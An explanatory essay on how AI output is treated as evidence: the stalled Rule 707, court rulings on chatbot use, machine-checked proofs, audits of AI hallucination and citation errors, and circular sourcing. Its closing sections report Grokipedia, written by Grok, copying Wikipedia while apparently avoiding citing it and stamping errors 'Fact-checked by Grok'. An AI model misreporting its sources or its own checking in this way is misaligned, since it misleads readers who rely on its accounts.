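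Other critics thought the rule too lax. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that the rule would increase the amount of unreliable testimony admitted. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert in every case. Law students at Syracuse University feared it would create a "low-friction pathway" for written chatbot opinions. Three lawyers named Redgrave proposed that AI output should never serve as expert testimony, although human experts could still rely on it.

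Roth replied that the existing rules already allow AI conclusions into evidence without an expert, so Rule 707 could only make admission harder. This is convincing as a matter of law but less convincing as a prediction about behaviour, because a rule that sets out how to offer AI evidence without an expert witness may encourage lawyers to try. The redraft reduces that risk by normally requiring an expert.

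Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the rules give parties too few ways at trial to expose flaws in machine output that cross-examination cannot reveal. In its note, the committee suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning seems a weak substitute for an expert having to admit to them that the program is wrong 20% of the time.

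Another dispute was whether a test designed for people suits machines. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for a January hearing objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, gave the example of training data, which Rule 702 does not mention. Capra answered that Rule 702 is flexible enough to deal with biased data, and that a separate standard would have odd results because courts would apply one test to a similarity score if an art historian relied on it and another to the same score if an assistant printed it out.

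### A rule on hold

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. It wanted to hear first from technologists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which had opposed the published rule, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that it wanted participants in the symposium to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

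Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The reasons include the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the fact that rulemaking moves more slowly than the technology.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that even if the proposed rule were revived, no version could take effect for more than three years. Federal judges will therefore keep applying Rule 702 to AI output presented by an expert, and the weaker authentication rules to output presented without one.

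### Bellin's alternative: treat it as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, agrees that the gap exists but would close it differently. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would normally exclude the testimony.

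Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. The federal definition covers only statements by people, and Bellin proposes extending it to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude "the chatbot said 1987" unless the resident found an exception that allowed it.

This would deal with the footbridge more simply than Rule 707 does. The hearsay rule applies to simple facts as well as opinions, so it would not matter whether a closing date is an expert question. Judges also use the hearsay rule constantly, whereas they would have to learn a new rule.

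The hearsay exceptions are the part of the framework that fits AI least well. The law admits an "excited utterance", for instance, because someone who has just seen a car crash has had little time to invent a story. The Haub Advocacy blog observed in 2025 that an AI system doesn't get startled, and most of the other exceptions also assume a human speaker. Bellin nonetheless considers the framework surprisingly well suited to AI.

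A chatbot's answer could be admitted under the residual exception, which covers a statement that fits no other exception if there are sufficient guarantees that it is trustworthy. The natural guarantee would be a good record on similar questions. The resident would then need much the same evidence as under Rule 707. The main difference is that a witness could no longer repeat an AI conclusion merely because nobody had classified it as expert opinion.

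The committee had set hearsay aside for a different reason. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and the committee wrote in its report that an AI process cannot be cross-examined. Roth has noted that many systems can answer questions. But a chatbot's replies to a lawyer would be more output of the same kind, given without an oath or a penalty for false answers. They could reveal an inconsistency that helps the opposing side, but they couldn't make up for a missing test of the system's reliability.

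HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes an article that applies the hearsay provisions of Britain's Criminal Justice Act 2003 to chatbot opinions and looks for lessons for Chinese law.

### What judges have done with chatbot answers

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a court in Saratoga County, New York, had to decide how much weight to give an expert's use of Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculation of a family trust's losses. The expert could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

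The judge asked Copilot, on three computers, what $250,000 would have become in a particular investment fund over about sixteen years. The answers were roughly $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. A calculation with fixed inputs should give one answer, although a difference of about 0.3% might not matter much in a rough estimate. The similarity of the three figures also doesn't show that any of them is right. When the judge asked whether Copilot's calculations were reliable enough for court, the reply recommended that experts verify them. This isn't evidence that the calculations were unreliable, since Copilot would presumably have given the same advice about a correct one.

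The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, in general or for this task, and did not trust the expert's figures. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the judge can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

A federal court in New York was more lenient in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025). An engineer had concluded that a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, had a defective design. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT, which confirmed his conclusion. The court saw "little risk" that this had affected his method and admitted his testimony because it was based on his own analysis and decades of experience.

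The two rulings are consistent. The engineer's opinion in *Ferlito* could stand without ChatGPT, so the court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was reliable. *Ferlito* does not treat the chatbot's agreement as extra evidence. If the engineer had described the maul as defective in his question, the model might have agreed only because of that wording.

Courts have treated experts more harshly when AI did part of their work. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court excluded an expert's declaration because he had not checked AI-drafted passages that contained fabricated citations. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert relied on two commercial scoring tools. He could not explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, which its seller described as AI-powered, but he could not connect its score to the value of a patent. He also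 gave equal weight to all its inputs, including the number of inventors named on a patent, without saying why. The court excluded his testimony.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta has used chatbots for a different purpose, to find out what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurer had refused to defend a landscaper after an accident on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The policy covered "landscaping", and Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing such a trampoline counted. Both answered yes. The court ruled against the landscaper on another ground, so the answers did not affect the result.

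A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, which would mean a longer sentence. Newsom asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The thirty answers differed in wording and length but had a common core. He argued that this variation is reassuring, because people also differ a little when they explain a phrase.

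The comparison with an instrument is more natural here than for the footbridge, because Newsom wanted to measure the ordinary use of a phrase and models learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing. He had few alternatives, since dictionaries seldom define a combination such as "physically restrained". Judges may also consult a dictionary without calling a lexicographer as a witness, because judges, not juries, decide what a legal text means.

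But no one had yet checked whether the chatbots' answers reflect what ordinary people mean. That would require asking a large sample of English speakers the same question and comparing the results. The three models had similar training, so their thirty answers are not independent opinions, and their agreement shows only that the models are consistent. Newsom presented the chatbots as a possible addition to dictionaries and other methods, and his experiments support no stronger claim.

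### Proofs that a computer can check

The best case for accepting AI output because it passed a test comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

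The conjecture concerns a kind of puzzle. There are many variables, each of which can take one of *k* values, and many rules that each link two variables. Under each rule, the value of one variable fixes the value of the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. The conjecture states that for any small positive numbers ε and δ there is some *k* for which the following task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method:

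tell puzzles in which at least 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which at most δ can.

If ε and δ are both 1%, for example, it is hard even to distinguish a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable. The result implies that for many practical optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

To check such a proof in Lean, someone writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, and the proof has to spell out every step in that language. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive it may look to a reader.

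If a proof checker is reliable enough, the reliability of the model that wrote the proof hardly matters. Suppose a model produces a million attempted proofs and only 1% are valid. A human referee who recognises every valid proof but also passes 5% of the invalid ones would accept 10,000 valid proofs and 49,500 invalid ones. Given the same attempts, a checker that also recognises every valid proof but wrongly passes only one invalid proof in a million would accept the 10,000 valid proofs and about one invalid one.

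Lean's kernel verifies that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the formal theorem means what mathematicians mean by the Unique Games Conjecture. For example, the conjecture lets *k* depend on ε and δ, so a version that required one value of *k* to work for every choice would be a different statement. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final theorem, and check that nobody has added a convenient axiom. This is usually a much smaller task than following the whole proof, and any expert can repeat it.

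In this arrangement the instrument is the checker, not the chatbot. A mathematician can run the checker herself, so she can rely on the theorem without trusting OpenAI, knowing which model wrote the proof or estimating how often the model is wrong.

Few claims in public argument can be checked this way. Nobody can derive the closing date of a footbridge from axioms. A resident could write a formal proof that if the bridge closed in 1987 and the council's agreement covers closures before 1988, then the council has to pay. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but the dispute is about the year, which is an assumption in the proof.

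Some AI output can be partly checked without trusting the AI. The expert in *Weber* could have avoided the question of Copilot's reliability by putting the fund's published returns into a spreadsheet and giving the court the formula. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, though they would still have had to trust the published returns. Running a model's code similarly shows whether it passes a set of tests, but not whether the tests cover every case. It is therefore worth asking whether part of an AI answer offered as evidence can be recalculated or run. The only comparable check for a date, a quotation or an account of what a witness said is to consult the record.

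## How often AI answers and their citations are wrong

Consulting the record takes time, and how often people need to do it depends on how often AI answers are wrong. An AI asked about the footbridge can fail in four ways. It can give the wrong year, cite a newspaper report that doesn't exist, cite a real report that doesn't mention the closure, or answer 1987 one day and 1989 the next. Published "hallucination rates" often combine several of these failures.

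### False claims

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions about the news. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

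Factual errors were much less common. Journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, inaccuracies in 20% and missing context in 14%, and some answers had more than one of these. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the others. All four were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers.

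How often answers had significant problems depended more on the question than on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. Three of them named Francis as pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The footbridge's closing date is as settled as the World Cup hosts, but it doesn't appear on thousands of web pages as the hosts do.

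The raters had an interest in the result, because they were judging how assistants used their own employers' reporting, and the report argues that publishers should have more control over that use. The prompts may also have affected the result, because each included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The report suggests this may be why Gemini so often credited claims to broadcasters without linking to them.

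The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The share with a significant inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and was no more accurate in the second round.

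Developers have since replaced those models, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. More recent tests are smaller and harder to calculate an error rate from. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on propaganda from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot identified the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search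 results did worse.

This comparison is useful because many people who don't ask a chatbot will use a search engine instead. But journalists tend to write about prominent propaganda, so a chatbot with web access can find their corrections. It would find none about the footbridge, because nobody has published one.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many of the answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three audits, in which chatbots could get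 the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

Chatbots now rarely decline to answer. In the EBU test, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, cited in the EBU report, found that refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. A resident who asks about an obscure bridge will therefore almost always get an answer, even if the system has found nothing to base it on.

### References that do not exist

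In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they wrote, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Systems that can search mostly no longer have such high rates. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave research agents unsolved biomedical questions and checked every reference. Nearly all the references from DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 existed. GLM-5.1 was the exception, and most of the references it invented were clinical trial registration numbers.

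Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many invented references authors fail to remove before publishing. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a model to remove entries that weren't academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some titles went unmatched even before ChatGPT because of misprints and gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess above that earlier rate.

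By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, its counterpart for biology. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which is popular in law and the social sciences. The team estimates that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the version published by a journal.

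A second audit of similar size produced a far lower figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026. Assuming about 50 references per paper, the 2025 figure is equivalent to roughly one fabricated reference in 16,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about one in 370, some forty times higher.

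The difference probably lies in what each team counted. Topaz and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, so they will have missed some. Zhao and colleagues measured a rise in unmatched titles, which other changes could add to, such as authors citing more recent work that the databases don't yet include. They still consider their figure a lower bound, because they accepted any reference as real if its title exists. The true rate could lie well inside this wide range. Both audits show a steep rise, but neither proves that a model wrote any particular reference.

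Invented references also appear in papers at computer science conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its staff checked what the software flagged and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

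In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues would have counted it as genuine, so comparing fields requires checking how each study defines an invented reference.

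### What a count of court cases can show

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about material that an AI invented, usually fake citations. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, noted that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. In April Charlotin had counted 1,352.

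The list gives a minimum number of cases and shows what lawyers and litigants got wrong and how judges responded. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. If lawyers halved their error rate but used AI for four times as many briefs, the number of bad briefs would double. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers start checking citations they used to trust.

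Tests of the tools can give an error rate because the total number of answers is known. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems with retrieval. The study counted wrong and badly supported answers as well as invented cases, and it tested products that are now old. The rate is for answers before a lawyer has checked them, so it doesn't show how many errors reach a court.

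### Real sources that do not support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* checked whether references existed and whether 4,649 real ones supported the sentences that cited them. An AI judge found full support for 37.4% and partial support for 46.7%, and rated the other 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Wrong references were about as common in answers that otherwise looked well grounded as in other answers, so readers couldn't use an answer's quality to decide which references to check.

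Those were difficult questions that nobody has answered, so the rates are probably higher than for everyday use. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of commercial tools in which the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The DRACO scores are marks against a scoring guide, so they can't be read as the share of correct claims.

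*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as agents that write long research reports searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while more superficial measures of citation quality stayed the same. A reader who only checked that the links worked would not have noticed the decline.

AI answers sometimes make correct claims without citing the pages that support them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split answers into single claims and compared each with the pages the agent had retrieved. Some claims were supported only by pages the agent had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 3.33 for factuality, slightly below the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, but readers have to find the supporting page themselves to check it.

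### The human baseline

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 "quotations", the field's term for any claim with a reference, including paraphrases. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong. 8.0% of quotations had a major error, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all, and 7.8% had a minor error, such as a slightly wrong number. Most of the remaining errors were references to a review article instead of the original study.

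The papers date from 1984 to 2022, so AI had little to do with these errors. The error rate did not improve over that period, and it varied so much between studies that a new study might find anything from 5% to 46%.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total error rate at 25.4%. Some of the older studies reported only how many references they had checked, which undercounts quotations because authors often cite the same reference more than once. When the researchers estimated the number of quotations and recalculated, the rate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0%.

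The closest comparison with AI is the share of real references that fail to support the claim:

| Text checked | No support | Partial support or minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical papers after peer review, 1984–2022 (Baethge and Jergas) | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Unedited answers from three research agents, 2026 (*OpenBioRQ*) | 10.6% to 15.9% | 46.7% |
| Unedited answers from commercial tools (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*) | 6% to 22% | Not separated |

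The first column suggests that AI tools are now in the same range as published researchers, with the best tools ahead. This is impressive because the researchers had colleagues, reviewers and editors to catch their mistakes, whereas nobody had edited the AI answers. The second column is harder to interpret because human raters looked for factual slips in the medical papers, while an AI judge decided what counted as partial support in *OpenBioRQ*. A strict judge could label many acceptable references as partial support.

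AI, however, invents references more often than people do. *Testing Our Foundations* found invented references only in the most recent papers it examined. Researchers may misremember what a paper showed, but they seldom make one up.

### Answers that change

A system can be right on average and still give different people different answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this with 544 prompts in families of four close variants. Most people find the prompts easy; one example is counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right consistently across a family. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

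Much of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

The result therefore shows what a 3% error rate means for someone who relies on a system repeatedly, not a separate defect in the best models. The rate is also higher than it would be for a random set of easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam provides little evidence about errors in dates and quotations.

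Rewording a factual question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put the same questions to about twenty models in several wordings. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the typical model's answers to 55% of the questions were right for some wordings and wrong for others. On school mathematics problems, the share was about 20%.

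SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions, is closest to the footbridge example. The typical model answered 6.5% of the questions correctly in at least one wording but only 0.5% in every wording. So when it got an obscure fact right, its success usually depended on the wording of the question. Scores this low suggest that few of the models were among the strongest, and a system with web search should do much better.

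Answers also change with time. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies in its daily test, including one where a model stopped giving an answer that had been coherent. An answer about who is pope should change when the pope does, but if an answer about a closing date in the 1980s changes, at least one version was wrong. A resident who asks five times and gets three different years can tell that the chatbot is unreliable on that date.

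### What better models change

Wikipedia's information page argues that a text that is 90% sound is a serious problem for an encyclopedia. This is a weaker argument against AI in particular, because people also make citation errors. Suppose an article has 20 citations and errors are independent. If each citation has a 94% chance of supporting its claim, the rate for the best commercial AI tool, there is a 29% chance that all 20 do. If 8% of citations have a major error, the rate in medical papers, there is a 19% chance that none of the 20 does. Anyone who rejects the AI article for its error rate alone should also reject the human one.

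The argument based on invented references will probably weaken too, because software can look up titles and newer systems invent fewer of them. But the audits show the number of invented references reaching print rising through early 2026, even as models improved. That number depends on how often models err, how many authors use AI and how many of those authors check the references.

Even as models improve, references that are real but don't support the claim will be harder to eliminate than invented ones. Errors will also remain difficult to correct. A newspaper can print a correction, but when a chatbot has given a thousand people the wrong year, there is no single text to correct. Its next version may give new users the right year without the correction reaching any of those thousand people.

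A study could settle much of what remains in dispute. It would take a random sample of the claims that people actually use AI to support, in town debates or encyclopedia articles, and give them to three groups: people with an ordinary search engine, AI systems with search, and people who start from an AI answer and check it. Judges who didn't know where each answer came from would read the cited sources and record false claims, invented references and unsupported claims separately. The researchers would repeat the AI questions on different days, in different wordings and after each new release, and report results for well-known and obscure facts separately.

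This study would not take an unusual amount of work. It would need about 880 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of telling an 8% error rate from a 12% one at the usual 5% significance level. A court could use the results for the second group to decide whether a system is reliable enough for a particular kind of question. The results for the third group would show journals whether a person who signs for AI text catches its errors. Wikipedia's editors could use those same results to decide whether to relax the ban on writing with AI, though their requirement for a published source doesn't depend on error rates.

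## How repetition hides a claim's machine origin

Wikipedia's requirement for a published source works only if the publisher had better grounds for the claim than a chatbot's answer. If a newspaper took the footbridge's closing date from a website whose owner had asked a chatbot, an editor who cites the newspaper passes on an unchecked AI answer. This is epistemic laundering, in which an unchecked claim gains credibility as it passes through respected outlets and its origin is obscured, which can happen without anyone being dishonest.

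It is unclear who first applied the term to AI, but several writers have coined similar ones. In the artist's web project *Laundr*, Leonard uses "epistemic language laundering" for the way a generated phrase comes to look like an established concept after AI explanations, search pages and automated summaries repeat it. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes "confidence laundering", in which weak evidence looks rigorous because AI has put it into regression tables with labelled confidence intervals, and the analyst typically believes the method is sound. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) uses "epistemic recursion" for AI text that feeds back into AI systems through the web.

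### Circular sourcing before chatbots

Wikipedia had this problem long before ChatGPT. In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe named it "citogenesis" in his webcomic *xkcd*. Someone adds an unsupported statement to Wikipedia, a hurried writer copies it into an article, and an editor then cites that article as the source for the statement.

In 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as evidence for it. *The New Yorker* documented the case in 2014.

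A nickname can become real if enough people use it, so Breves's joke arguably became a fact. But repeating the wrong year for a bridge's closure doesn't make it correct.

People could trace the aardvark claim to Breves because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. With a chatbot, the only record of an answer is often in the user's account. A chatbot can also give many people the same wrong answer separately, so two websites may both give 1987 although neither owner has seen the other's site. A reader who checks whether one site copied the other will find no evidence that it did.

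### How the year comes back with references

For the footbridge, the loop might run like this:

| Step | What a reader sees | Where the year came from |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a local history website asks a chatbot | "The bridge closed in 1987", with no source | The chatbot's answer |
| A newspaper prints a feature on old bridges | 1987, credited to "a local historian" | The website |
| An editor adds the year to Wikipedia | 1987, with a reference to the newspaper | The newspaper |
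| A resident asks a chatbot that can search the web | 1987, with links to Wikipedia and the newspaper | Both pages, and through them the first answer |

The website's owner was careless, and the reporter should have asked him how he knew. The Wikipedia editor cited a published source, as the rules require, and the second chatbot summarised its pages correctly. The links in its answer work and the pages support the claim, so the answer would pass the citation tests that catch most AI errors. If the owner later corrects his page, 1987 will still appear in the newspaper and on Wikipedia.

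A claim can also lose its origin inside a single AI system. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that AI agents treat moving information as justifying it. An agent might send a question to a tool that is itself a language model, then treat the reply as a finding because it came from a tool. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the result to the Gettier problem, which concerns justified beliefs that are true only by luck, such as the belief of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. They argue that the design of these agents, rather than an accident as with the clock, separates the reason for accepting a claim from whatever makes it true.

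### Counting reports that share an origin

The damage done by hidden copying is easy to calculate. Suppose the resident starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the bridge closed in 1987, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a report that is five times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false).

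Multiplying 1/4 by 5 gives odds of 5 to 4, or a probability of 56%. If she finds three such reports and their writers worked independently, she multiplies by 5 three times, which gives odds of 125 to 4, or 97%.

Now suppose that two of the three writers copied the first. Both copiers would have printed 1987 whether it was right or wrong, so their reports don't change the odds, and she should still be 56% confident. If she mistakes the copies for independent reports, she will be almost certain of a claim that is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

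The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the same structure in 2001, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence to his word, however many of them there are. But a follower who would sometimes have noticed a mistake does add some. If a newspaper copies the year from the website, printing every correct date but catching a quarter of the wrong ones, its report multiplies the odds that the date is right by 4/3. That raises the resident's confidence from 56% to about 63%, whereas a second independent report would raise it to 86%.

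Usually she won't know whether the writers copied. Suppose she thinks the three are as likely to have worked independently as to share one origin, and that a writer working independently would give 1987 half the time if it is right and a tenth of the time if it is wrong. After finding three reports that all say 1987, she should be only about 61% confident that the year is right. Copying produces agreement, so the three matching years are also evidence that the writers copied.

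Asking three chatbots is not a good way to check a claim, because different developers train their models on much of the same text. *Technohybridism* (2026), a philosophical paper on how AI wording spreads through a society, treats models' proposals as correlated at the source. People who adopt these proposals can agree without ever having been in contact.

### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

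Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, is the largest public example of AI-generated text that other AI systems cite. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and offered Grokipedia as the alternative. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice, required by Wikipedia's licence, that the content came from Wikipedia. Yet Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, or about once in every 100,000 citations. 404 Media found pages containing the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that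 Grok had instructions not to cite Wikipedia.

Some copies lacked even the notice. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India did not credit Wikipedia, but it contained the same slip as Wikipedia's article, "Commissioned on 1996". Scholars of old manuscripts also treat shared mistakes as evidence of copying, since two scribes may take a correct sentence from different sources but are unlikely to make the same odd error independently.

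Overall similarity is weaker evidence of copying, because two independently written encyclopedias would also resemble each other on the same subject. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), an analysis for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subject and found an average similarity score of 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. The notices and the typo, however, leave little doubt that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, so a chatbot that cites both for a fact may be presenting one report as two.

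Where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia, its sources were often worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that outlets Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. Sites that Wikipedia has blacklisted appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of its total citations. Wikipedia's own ratings favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of the foundation that runs it, but a set of ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result.

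It's less clear whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on academic sources. Of the 100 websites each cited most, 19 of Grokipedia's were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. By contrast, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which classified the citations in matched articles, found that Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 69% of pairs drawn from Wikipedia's most-revised articles and in 88% of pairs on core topics. Both findings can be right, because the top 100 sites account for only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations and the samples cover different articles.

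### Errors with a label of approval

Many Grokipedia articles carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often had no citation or one that didn't support it. The entry on the singer Feist, for example, cited a 2017 article for the claim that her father died in May 2021.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair (2026), reports that Grokipedia had two articles about him. One gave him the minor-league baseball career of another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The other contained 32 errors, but only seven of them seemed to have no source. He still thinks Wikipedia could learn from the site, because Grok is good at finding details on obscure web pages. Using AI this way worked in Bayer's fact-checking experiment, where a person checked each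 lead before changing an article.

A statement with the label is little more likely to be true than one without it. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok had become the main source of suggested edits and also judged them. A model that got a fact wrong when writing an article may well get it wrong again when reviewing the article.

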